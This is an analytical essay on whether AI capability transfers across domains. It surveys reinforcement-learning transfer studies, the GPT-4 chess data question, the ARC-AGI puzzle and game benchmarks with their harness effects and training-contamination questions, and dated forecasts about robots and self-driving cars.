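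Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already covered mathematics, programming and science heavily, so almost any practice in reasoning brought out what the model knew. In the bottleneck equation, these domains would have a high r before the experiment began. The researchers did not measure how much of each domain the model had seen, so this remains a hypothesis, but *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives it some support. In that study, training small models on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the replies, improved their mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics did not improve their open-ended answers, which got better only when something could score them, as Karpathy's argument about missing scores would predict.

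Mathematical training failed to transfer to zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model that other researchers had built from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a focus on mathematics, scored 47.5% on a hard mathematics contest, compared with 34.9% for the general model that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on all six domains. On zebra puzzles, the mathematics model scored 0.5% and the general model, which had been trained on them, scored 45.2%. Unfamiliar answer formats may explain part of the gap, but the result is still surprising, since most people would expect a strong contest mathematician to solve some logic puzzles.

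Harder training problems did not broaden the benefits either. Training on mostly difficult mathematics problems instead of a mixed set raised the smaller model's contest score from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered its score on simple programming tasks from 82.3% to 73.1%.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that the benefit to other domains varied sharply depending on which domain a model was trained on. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) studied agents, which are models that act over many steps, and found that training in one environment often made them worse in others. Training on simulated science experiments or a box-pushing puzzle harmed performance in other environments less than training on a simulated online shop did.

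### How the training method changes the answer

Outside mathematics, imitation usually did more harm than reinforcement learning. In the 2026 experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, it lowered every one of Gemma's scores on other subjects. Some fell to zero, which suggests that the model had stopped giving answers the scoring program could read, rather than forgotten all its science. But imitation raised Qwen's score on graduate-level science to 56.1%, compared with 47.3% for reinforcement learning. The solutions came from a larger Qwen model, so they may have suited Qwen better than Gemma. Within mathematics, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also found that transfer to other tests appeared with reinforcement learning, after an imitation stage had failed to produce it.

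One likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does, because the model trains on its own attempts. Huan and colleagues had their trained models write a resignation email and counted the tokens whose ranking had shifted from the original model's. Reinforcement learning had shifted 14 tokens and imitation 158. Those shifted by imitation included many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are more typical of mathematics solutions.

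Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose a more detailed explanation. In their theory, a model first chooses a method and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning makes it favour methods that worked in training. If the model carries out every method perfectly, its success on a new task becomes:

success after training = P(method is favoured and works here) / P(method is favoured)

Both probabilities describe the model before training. Suppose that, on a new kind of puzzle, it uses algebra 50% of the time, lists cases 30% of the time and draws a diagram 20% of the time. Suppose also that training on mathematics eliminates diagrams and keeps the other two methods in the same proportion. If only listing cases works, the success rate rises from 30% to 30/80, or 37.5%. If only diagrams work, it falls from 20% to zero. If none of the three works, it stays at zero.

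The researchers tested this on 240 questions with 16 answers each. After training, the average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. But 12.7% of answers used a method that the untrained model had not tried in its 16 attempts. The untrained model might have used some of these methods given more attempts, and others may be new. If training mostly changes how often the model uses methods it already has, it offers little to a domain where none of those methods work.

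### Whether larger models transfer more

All these models are small by 2026 standards, and Amodei's argument from GPT-1 and GPT-2 suggests that generalization improves with scale and variety. Two of the studies varied model size while keeping the training recipe fixed. *Where and What to Reward?* found the same lopsided transfer in all the small models it tested. Cheng, Hao and colleagues covered a wider range and found very similar patterns of transfer at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Open-Reasoner-Zero's zebra score was also near zero at both sizes. These two sizes differ by less than a factor of five, which is too little to rule out a different pattern in frontier models, but the results show no sign of a change with size.

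Experiments on much larger models do find transfer. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On one that requires building complete software systems, which the training tasks did not include, its successes rose from 1 in 20 to 5 in 20. On another, which includes science, hardware and media tasks, its score rose from 1.4% to 12.1%.

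The researchers compared the model's work before and after training. On one benchmark, the untrained model's typical failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, so it often had the knowledge but didn't complete the task. On tasks it newly solved, the trained model kept track of every requirement, tested its work more thoroughly and avoided breaking what already worked. The researchers conclude that it had learned to finish a job. Such habits could help with almost any long computer task.

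These benchmarks are all close to programming. The same paper also summarises an experiment with less similar domains, in which training a model on office work, with no software tasks, raised its score on a programming benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, which trained the 357-billion-parameter GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks at a simulated computer-parts retailer. The model's success rate on new tasks at the same retailer rose by 11.4 percentage points. Its score on Toolathlon, which covers 32 applications from online shops to server management, rose by 6.8 points, from 18.8% to 25.6%.

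The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such tasks teach general skills. Each experiment also used a single model, so none can show that transfer grows with model size. Outsiders have only anecdotes about transfer in the most capable commercial models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken without being explicitly trained to do so. OpenAI has the training data and everything else needed to test such claims, but outsiders cannot check what o3 was trained on.

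### The chess example

Karpathy said that GPT-4 outplayed GPT-3.5 at chess because OpenAI had added chess data. If he is right, this example shows how easily people can mistake the effect of added data for transfer from other domains. The AI-written summary of his talk, which MarketNews reposted, presents the data only as a possible cause.

Willison (2024) quotes a December 2023 OpenAI paper confirming that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all of them by players rated 1800 Elo or higher. That is a strong amateur level, so someone had selected the games carefully. Willison also noted in November 2024 that no other company's models had shown any talent for chess. If chess skill followed from general capability alone, the best of those models should have had some.

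Chess data can also produce decent play without any general ability. Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, trained a 50-million-parameter language model, 3,500 times smaller than GPT-3, from scratch on only chess games. After a day of training, it played at about 1300 Elo and made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A similar model reached 1500 with a few more days of training.

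The comparison with GPT-3.5 is weak. The passage that Willison quotes does not include how much chess data the older model was trained on, so it does not establish that OpenAI added any for GPT-4. One version of GPT-3.5 also played at around 1800 Elo, so the older model was not uniformly weak at chess. Nobody outside OpenAI has compared GPT-4 with an otherwise identical model trained without chess data. Karpathy's account is still plausible, and chess is poor evidence for transfer, but how much of the improvement came from chess data is unknown.

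### What developers' spending reveals

Developers know more about transfer than they publish, but their purchases might offer some evidence. They buy separate practice environments for many programs and jobs, which is what they would do if each skill needed separate work. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business, report prices of about $20,000 for a replica of a website and up to $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000.

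These prices are small next to the cost of computing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a developer spends $480 to have a model attempt a task 64 times, at 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, and $2,400 if it reuses the task in five training runs. Mechanize sells such tasks and benefits if buyers think quality is worth paying for, but the low price of tasks relative to computing explains why a firm might buy specialised ones even if skills transferred well.

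Suppose practice on other software improves a model's spreadsheet skills 60% as fast as practice on spreadsheets. Matching the gain from 1,000 spreadsheet tasks would then take about 1,670 tasks on other software. At $1,000 to buy each task and $2,400 to run it, the extra 670 would cost about $2.3 million, far more than a replica of a spreadsheet program. Buying the extra tasks could still be the better deal if they also improved many other skills the developer wanted.

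The kinds of training tasks developers buy are better evidence of transfer between domains than the amount they spend. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking, while demand for office tasks was growing quickly. If training on mathematics helped models handle expense reports, developers would have less reason to pay for replicas of office software. But developers would also buy fewer mathematics problems once their models had mastered most of them.

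A developer could settle much of this by leaving one program out of the training set and checking whether the model improves on it as much as on the others. The GLM experiment was similar: the model trained at one simulated company and then used applications it had not practised on. Its gain there was about 60% of its gain at the retailer. The ratio is rough because the two tests differ in difficulty, but it suggests that general skills carry over to new software, as Amodei argues, and that developers still have good reason to buy the specialised exercises.

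## Abstract puzzles and unfamiliar games: the ARC-AGI tests

When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained small models on other subjects, the models barely improved at ARC-AGI puzzles, but commercial models have improved greatly. On the first version, OpenAI's language models rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, then to 87.5% that December. Two harder versions followed, and AI systems have now scored above 90% on both. Abstract puzzles are the clearest case of a lagging domain catching up. People made forecasts before several of these results.

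### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet released the first puzzles in 2019 with *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A program that has played millions of games of Go may be superhuman at Go and still be unable to learn a new board game from three examples. Developers can make a program skilled at a task by giving it enough data, so Chollet wanted a test where preparation would be of little use.

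The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop to run contests on the puzzles, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, up to 30 cells by 30, in ten colours. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The rules draw only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as symmetry and the persistence of objects.

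Here is a small invented puzzle in the same style. The numbers stand for colours, with 0 for an empty cell and 5 for grey.

```
Example 1           Example 2           Example 3           Test
0 2 0     0 2 0     0 0 0     0 0 0     4 0 6     4 0 6     0 7 2     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 2 0     3 0 0  →  3 0 0     5 0 0  →  5 0 6     0 0 5  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 2 0     0 0 0     3 0 0     0 0 0     0 0 6     8 0 0     ? ? ?
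```

In the second example, the cell above the 3 stays empty, so colours seem to run downwards only. The first example alone would also fit the rule "fill the whole column". In the third example, the grey cell blocks the 4 and does not run down itself. In the test grid, the 7 therefore runs to the bottom, the grey cell blocks the 2, and the 8 is already at the bottom. The answer, row by row, is 0 7 2, then 0 7 5, then 8 7 0. The examples don't include colours 7 or 8, so the solver needs a rule about colours in general.

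A solver can test any proposed rule on the examples before using it, so a computer can, without human help, generate thousands of guesses and discard those that fail. Many of the successful systems use this approach.

### Four years of scaling

For years, results supported Chollet's forecast that scaling up language models would not be enough to solve the puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored close to 0% and GPT-4o reached 5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) notes that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score by any kind of system never exceeded about 34%. The winner of a 2020 contest had already reached 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations.

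In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to show that language models could do much better. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes the result of about six days' work. GPT-4o received each puzzle as images and text and wrote Python programs that might express the rule. Greenblatt's software ran the programs on the examples and used the results to choose an answer. With around 8,000 programs per puzzle, the method got 50% of a public test set right, according to a passage by Greenblatt quoted in *State of the art*, a collection of notes on ARC research. ARC Prize also reports a score of 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

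GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly and 43% to 50% when combined with a search for programs. The comparison is imperfect because the scores come from different sets of puzzles and GPT-4o may have seen the public ones in training, but the gain is too large to dismiss. It is evidence against the view that language models had nothing to contribute to these puzzles. It also fits the other part of Chollet's forecast, that progress would come from adding a program search.

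Contestants also adapted models to each puzzle through test-time training, in which the system makes extra practice examples from the puzzle, for instance by rotating or recolouring the grids, and trains on them before it answers. The best score in the foundation's 2024 contest rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024).

### The o3 result and the forecasts before it

Forecasters expected AI to take longer to score 85% than it did. On the Metaculus question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%*, the median forecast was July 2026, with half the probability between June 2025 and March 2028. Only four people took part, so this is weak evidence of what experts believed.

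On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published scores for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which was not yet on sale. Semi-private puzzles are hidden from the public, but ARC Prize sends them to companies' servers for testing.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | $167 |
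| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | $1,900 |

The costs are later estimates by ARC Prize, which had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

Metaculus counted the 85% question as settled that day, about 18 months before the median forecast. Greenblatt's own prediction market, Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, included a cost limit, so the same result did not clearly settle it. One trader argued that o3 should not count because the run above 85% cost far too much, while another noted how close the cheaper run had come.

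Another market, Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, stood at 49% at one point. Nobody claimed the prize that year, but the organisers had by then moved the contest to harder puzzles, so a forecaster could have been right about how fast AI would improve and still lost the bet.

In Chollet's account, a language model stores millions of small programs and retrieves the one that fits a prompt, but it cannot combine them into a new program when a puzzle needs one. He thought o3 could do this by searching through many possible lines of reasoning in words and judging which were promising. He wrote that o3's result "proves that architecture is everything" and that no amount of extra computing would have let GPT-4 match it.

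That conclusion was stronger than the evidence. Chollet acknowledged that he could only speculate about how o3 worked. OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The score shows that o3 could solve hidden puzzles of a type it had been trained on, but not how much of the gain came from that training.

In the same article, Chollet forecast that o3 might score under 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95% without training.

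### ARC-AGI-2 and refinement loops

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The grids look the same, but the rules take more steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. ARC Prize (2025) reported at launch that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 3%. Chollet's forecast was therefore right by a wide margin, although OpenAI confirmed that this was not the model he had seen. Scores then climbed quickly:

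| Date | System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | hidden | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | hidden | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | hidden | 54% | about $30 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's software | public | 75% | under $8 |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | hidden | 91.25% | not reported |

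The first three rows come from ARC Prize (2025) and the fourth from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

Poetiq is a startup whose software runs a refinement loop around another company's model. The loop generates a possible rule, checks it, and uses the errors to improve the next attempt. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself at $0.81 per puzzle. The loop raised that score by 23 percentage points at almost 40 times the cost. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the improvement is not specific to one model.

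Reasoning models do something similar inside a single answer. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens on one puzzle, while Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to test a rule, reject it if it fails and try another.

Contest entries face tighter limits. They run offline, so they cannot use a commercial model, and the 2025 contest allowed about $0.42 of computing per puzzle. In Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?*, traders at one point put the chance at 45% for the prize, which they understood would go to the first open-source system to score at least 85%.

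Four teams passed that mark in the 2026 contest. The winning score a year earlier was 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation published the results on 4 December and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, competed under the name Fields Model. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms that the test puzzles were hidden and the system ran offline.

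### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment to learn what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't matter.

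The designers tried to rule out shortcuts. They avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games, and they rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. They also made the hidden games harder than the 25 public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. To check that people could play the games, the foundation recorded 2,893 attempts at candidate games by 486 members of the public.

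Its score measures how efficiently a player learns. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level on first meeting it, and the AI needs a actions, then:

level score = (h / a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. An AI that takes slightly fewer actions than the person earns a small bonus, up to a cap. Only actions in the game count, so time spent thinking between moves doesn't affect the score.

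Later levels carry more weight because they combine what the player learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. Suppose an AI finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as a human and never passes the fourth. It scores 25% on each of the first three levels, which are worth 6/15 of the total, so it gets only 10% for the game despite finishing three of the five levels.

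The human benchmark is also a higher bar than it sounds. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The typical human action count comes only from people who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

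### From under 1% to 99.9% in six months

At launch, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4% and GPT-5.4 at 0.2%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

OpenAI's researchers found that score odd, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They traced much of the trouble to the harness, the software around a model that decides what it sees, remembers and can do during a test. The official harness had two features that made it hard to learn:

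- After every action, it discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them.
- Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could look back at roughly 40 screens at most.

OpenAI changed both by keeping the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, using compaction, which condenses a long history into a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

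Other groups went further and built harnesses that included a method for playing the games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves. The paper reported 99% on the public games with two Claude models. Rerunning the low-scoring games with a stronger model and keeping the better result helped raise that score, which ARC Prize had not verified.

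The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses like this. In its earlier tests, a harness that Duke University researchers built raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. People who have seen some of the games can build their own understanding into a harness, and the score then partly measures their understanding.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a much bigger advance without a harness designed for the games. It scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the official harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

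With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize said it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, because even an AI that could finish a game would need many more experiments than a person. Instead, it found that results were closer to all or nothing, and that once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

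Astra was still expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Chollet's definition concerns experience, so the cost of computing does not count against Astra, but it would matter to a business choosing between Astra and a person.

### Why one model has two scores

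The official harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. It provides all the information needed to solve a game, but the model carries forward only what it writes in its visible notes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as the provider's own products do.

The standard score is better for comparing companies, since no model benefits from a special interface. It also reflects whether a model can work out for itself what it will need to remember, which the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to do. The provider's score is a better guide to what customers will get.

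The provider's harness is also closer to the conditions for the human players, who remembered their own thinking from one move to the next. The standard harness is more like asking someone with severe memory loss to play from notes. The 96% figure comes from the provider's harness, so it compares people and AI on roughly equal terms in this respect.

Memory mattered more for Astra than the amount of reasoning, which OpenAI lets users set. Across the reasoning settings, Astra scored 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and 96.7% to 99.9% with the provider's. Even with reasoning set to "none", the provider's harness raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Preserved reasoning can hardly explain all of that gain, so the handling of long histories probably mattered too.

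The gap between harnesses persists in newer models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider's harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%. A forecast made in early 2026 that AI would "solve ARC-AGI-3" by December could have been judged right or wrong depending on the harness.

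### Did general capability pass a threshold?

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 look very much like the S-shaped curve in the general-factor equation. GPT-4o scored 5%, and o3 scored 76% on its cheaper run. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o scored 6% and o3 scored 84% on practice problems for a mathematics contest, though the o3 tested on ARC-AGI-1 was an earlier version. Scores therefore rose about as suddenly on the puzzles, which Chollet had designed to be hard for language models, as on contest mathematics.

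The two models are 15 points apart on Epoch AI's index and scored 5% and 76%, which implies a curve with a steepness of about 0.27, within the range of the benchmarks in the earlier examples. GPT-4, at 126 on the index, would have scored about 2% on the same curve. Under the general-factor view, we should therefore have expected four years of scores near zero from models far below the threshold. People who took these scores as proof that scaling had failed made the mistake that Erdil warns about.

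ARC-AGI-3 fits the curve less well. Even at a steepness of 0.29, the highest in those examples, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% would require a gain of about 20 points of capability. At the pace Epoch AI measured after the first reasoning models, that gain would take 17 months, but the score rose that much in six. Progress may have sped up in 2026, and the squared scoring rule holds down scores for inefficient play, so this is only a mild problem for the threshold explanation.

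Better evidence for it comes from comparing the effect of a new model with the effect of a new harness.

| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and history condensed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra with the poor memory did better than Sol with the good one, even though Astra's games were harder. Memory was a bottleneck, but fixing it was not enough for Sol. Something about Astra, the newer model, made a larger difference, and models from Anthropic and Google made similar gains within months. We would expect this if general capability had passed a threshold, but also if all three companies had trained on similar games.

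### Was a missing ingredient supplied?

Supporters of the missing-ingredient view can point to base models, which are pretrained but have not learned to reason at length before answering. As of March 2026, the newest ones still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Developers had trained them with far more data and computing than OpenAI used for GPT-3, so if scale alone were enough, these models should have caught up by then.

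Greenblatt's result also supports this conclusion, since adding search to the same model raised its score roughly tenfold. Poetiq's loop and the memory settings improved scores without changing the model too. Together, these results are good evidence that search, checking and memory contribute something that pretraining does not.

The timing also fits this view. Performance on puzzles and contest mathematics improved sharply once reasoning models arrived in late 2024, while base models stayed behind, as expected if both domains had lacked the same mechanism. For ARC-AGI-1, this view explains more than the threshold reading because it identifies what changed.

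But the ingredient was far less specific to puzzles than the domain-bottleneck view might suggest. Developers could train models to reason on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and this training also improved their results on grid puzzles, so a forecast based only on general progress, without any knowledge of puzzles, would have been right.

The view was also worse at forecasting later results. In December 2025, ARC Prize expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas. If Astra contains one, OpenAI has not said what it is. The known changes to the harness, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history, were already used in OpenAI's products.

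Astra's style of play makes the question harder to settle. It kept notes in a compact notation of its own, with objects, coordinates and rules. When ARC Prize let it run code, it built programs for each game, such as a maze solver that it later extended to handle moving guards. Chollet could call this a search for programs, LeCun a world model, and Marcus symbol manipulation. Each had named an ingredient without specifying a test that would show whether a system like Astra had it.

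### Or did developers train for the format?

By 2025, the four biggest American laboratories were all reporting ARC scores when they released models, which gave them a reason to train for the tests. A company can have a model invent and solve puzzles, keep the solutions that pass an automatic check, and train the model on them, repeating this millions of times. The hidden puzzles are then no longer unfamiliar to the model, even if nobody has leaked them.

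When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, but said it could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had helped. OpenAI had acknowledged training o3 on ARC data.

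The foundation designs each new version of the test around what current models cannot do, so low scores at launch are almost guaranteed. The best models had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-1 by early 2026, but scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 that March. The drop may suggest that they had not learned to adapt to anything new, since a change of format should otherwise have hurt less, but it is weak evidence of why they fail. The standard harness also held the early scores down.

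Format training is a weaker explanation for ARC-AGI-3. The hidden games have different mechanics from the public ones, so learning the public games should help only a little. Developers could have generated thousands of lookalike games, but inventing a good game is harder than inventing a grid puzzle. The foundation's staff found coming up with ideas for games one of the hardest parts of the job. OpenAI had studied the test by July, since it published an article about it, but nobody outside the company knows what it trained Astra on.

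GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, but its success in a game unrelated to ARC suggests that this score understated its ability to learn a new game. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which the model beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could not have memorised the challenge, although the game was not wholly unfamiliar because it has a well-known predecessor.

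### What very small solvers show

Some of the most informative scores come from systems that can do nothing except solve ARC puzzles.

| System | Size | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 parameters | 20% | about 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million parameters | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | small; trained from scratch for 67 cents | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | no neural network | not reported | 13% |

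CompressARC starts from random numbers and trains on one puzzle at a time, with no other data. It looks for the simplest description that accounts for the examples, which takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. GPT-3, with about 2.3 million times as many parameters, scored zero. The Tiny Recursive Model drafts an answer and improves it in up to 16 steps. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an ordinary language-model design that matches the Tiny Recursive Model after training on the puzzles for an hour and a half.

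AlexNot searches for short programs without using a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. When they combined AlexNot with NVARC, the 2025 contest winner, the combination scored 31.5%, compared with 24% for NVARC alone, so the two systems evidently solve different puzzles. By December 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.7% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

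On the games, too, a small network scored higher than the best commercial models, though they played different games. The winner of a preview contest in mid-2025 used a network that learned which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.6% on three hidden games. In March 2026, the best commercial models scored 0.5% or less on the full set.

These results show that a system can do fairly well on ARC without broad general capability. They support the missing-ingredient view in one respect, because most of these systems adapt to each puzzle or search for its rule, as Chollet said they would have to. They also count against using ARC scores to measure general intelligence, because a program that solves 45% of the puzzles but cannot read a sentence has a narrow skill, much like a chess program.

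The small systems do much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where the rules need more steps, so general capability may still matter on harder puzzles. But the winning contest entry, which ran offline, has now scored 91.25% on those puzzles. Both general models and specialised systems have therefore reached top scores.

The next version may separate the explanations better. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Its first scores will probably be low whichever explanation is right, because its designers will choose tasks that today's models fail. A fairer test would take models finished before anyone outside the foundation had seen the format, let them keep their reasoning between steps, and give them unfamiliar tasks not selected for difficulty. Those models should do badly if format training explains most of the recent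 gains, and learning the tasks as quickly as people do would show that the gains are more general.

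## Robots and self-driving cars: predictions and outcomes

Driving and housework are both physical, but by late 2026 AI had got much further with driving. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California that September, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Fung noted that robots still could not reliably do a load of laundry.

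Many of the best-known forecasts of when robots and self-driving cars would advance failed, but most of those were about a company's own plans, so they are weak evidence about whether lagging domains improve as general capability does.

### Forecasts with deadlines

Rodney Brooks has one of the longest public forecasting records among the sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has scored them every year since. Most are claims that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, usually predicts that something will happen by a given date.

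Musk's forecasts are wrong if a robot arrives late. Brooks predicts that a technology will arrive "no earlier than" a given date, so he is wrong only if it arrives early, and he counts as correct if it never arrives. His high success rate is therefore partly a result of this wording, and the cases where a technology arrived before his date are more informative than his correct predictions.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his 2018 predictions had held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. For example, he had expected electric cars to reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in August 2026, he marked five more predictions about cars and robots as correct before their dates because he saw no chance of anyone beating those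 dates.

The table shows where forecasts from both sides stood in early December 2026.

| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Based mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and technology executives, by 2017 | 18 forecasts about self-driving cars | 2025 or earlier | all missed | firms' plans |
| Musk, April 2019 | over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | missed | Tesla's plans |
| Musk, July 2024 | useful humanoids working inside Tesla, then high production for other companies | 2025, then 2026 | missed | Tesla's plans |
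| Musk, 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | end of 2025 | missed | Tesla's plans |
| Brett Adcock of Figure, February 2025 | first tests of Figure's humanoids in homes | end of 2025 | no task or success rate to score | Figure's plans |
| Sergey Levine, September 2025 | robots that can run a household by themselves | about 2030 (median) | open | general models and robot data |
| Jensen Huang, January 2026 | "the ChatGPT moment for robotics is here" | already | too vague to score | AI progress and Nvidia's products |
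| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | robotics "revolutionized" | 2028 to 2031 | open | general AI progress |
| Brooks, 2018 | no driverless taxi with free choice of stops in a major US city | before 2032 | wrong by most customers' standards; Brooks disputes this | pace of past technology |
| Brooks, 2018 | no driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | before 2028 | open, probably right | pace of past technology |
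| Brooks, 2018 | no robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | before 2028 | open, probably right | pace of past technology |
| Brooks, January 2026 | Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel is "years away from any realistic deployment" | none given | wrong, with rides from September 2026 | Tesla's record |

The first row comes from a chart Brooks has kept since 2017, which lists 20 predictions. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some as much as seven years earlier, and by his count none had come true by then.

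Musk's and Adcock's forecasts depended on their own companies' factories, permits and budgets. Even if general models had improved twice as fast, Tesla would still have needed to design a durable hand and find suppliers who could make it. The failure of such a forecast is therefore not evidence against the general-factor view.

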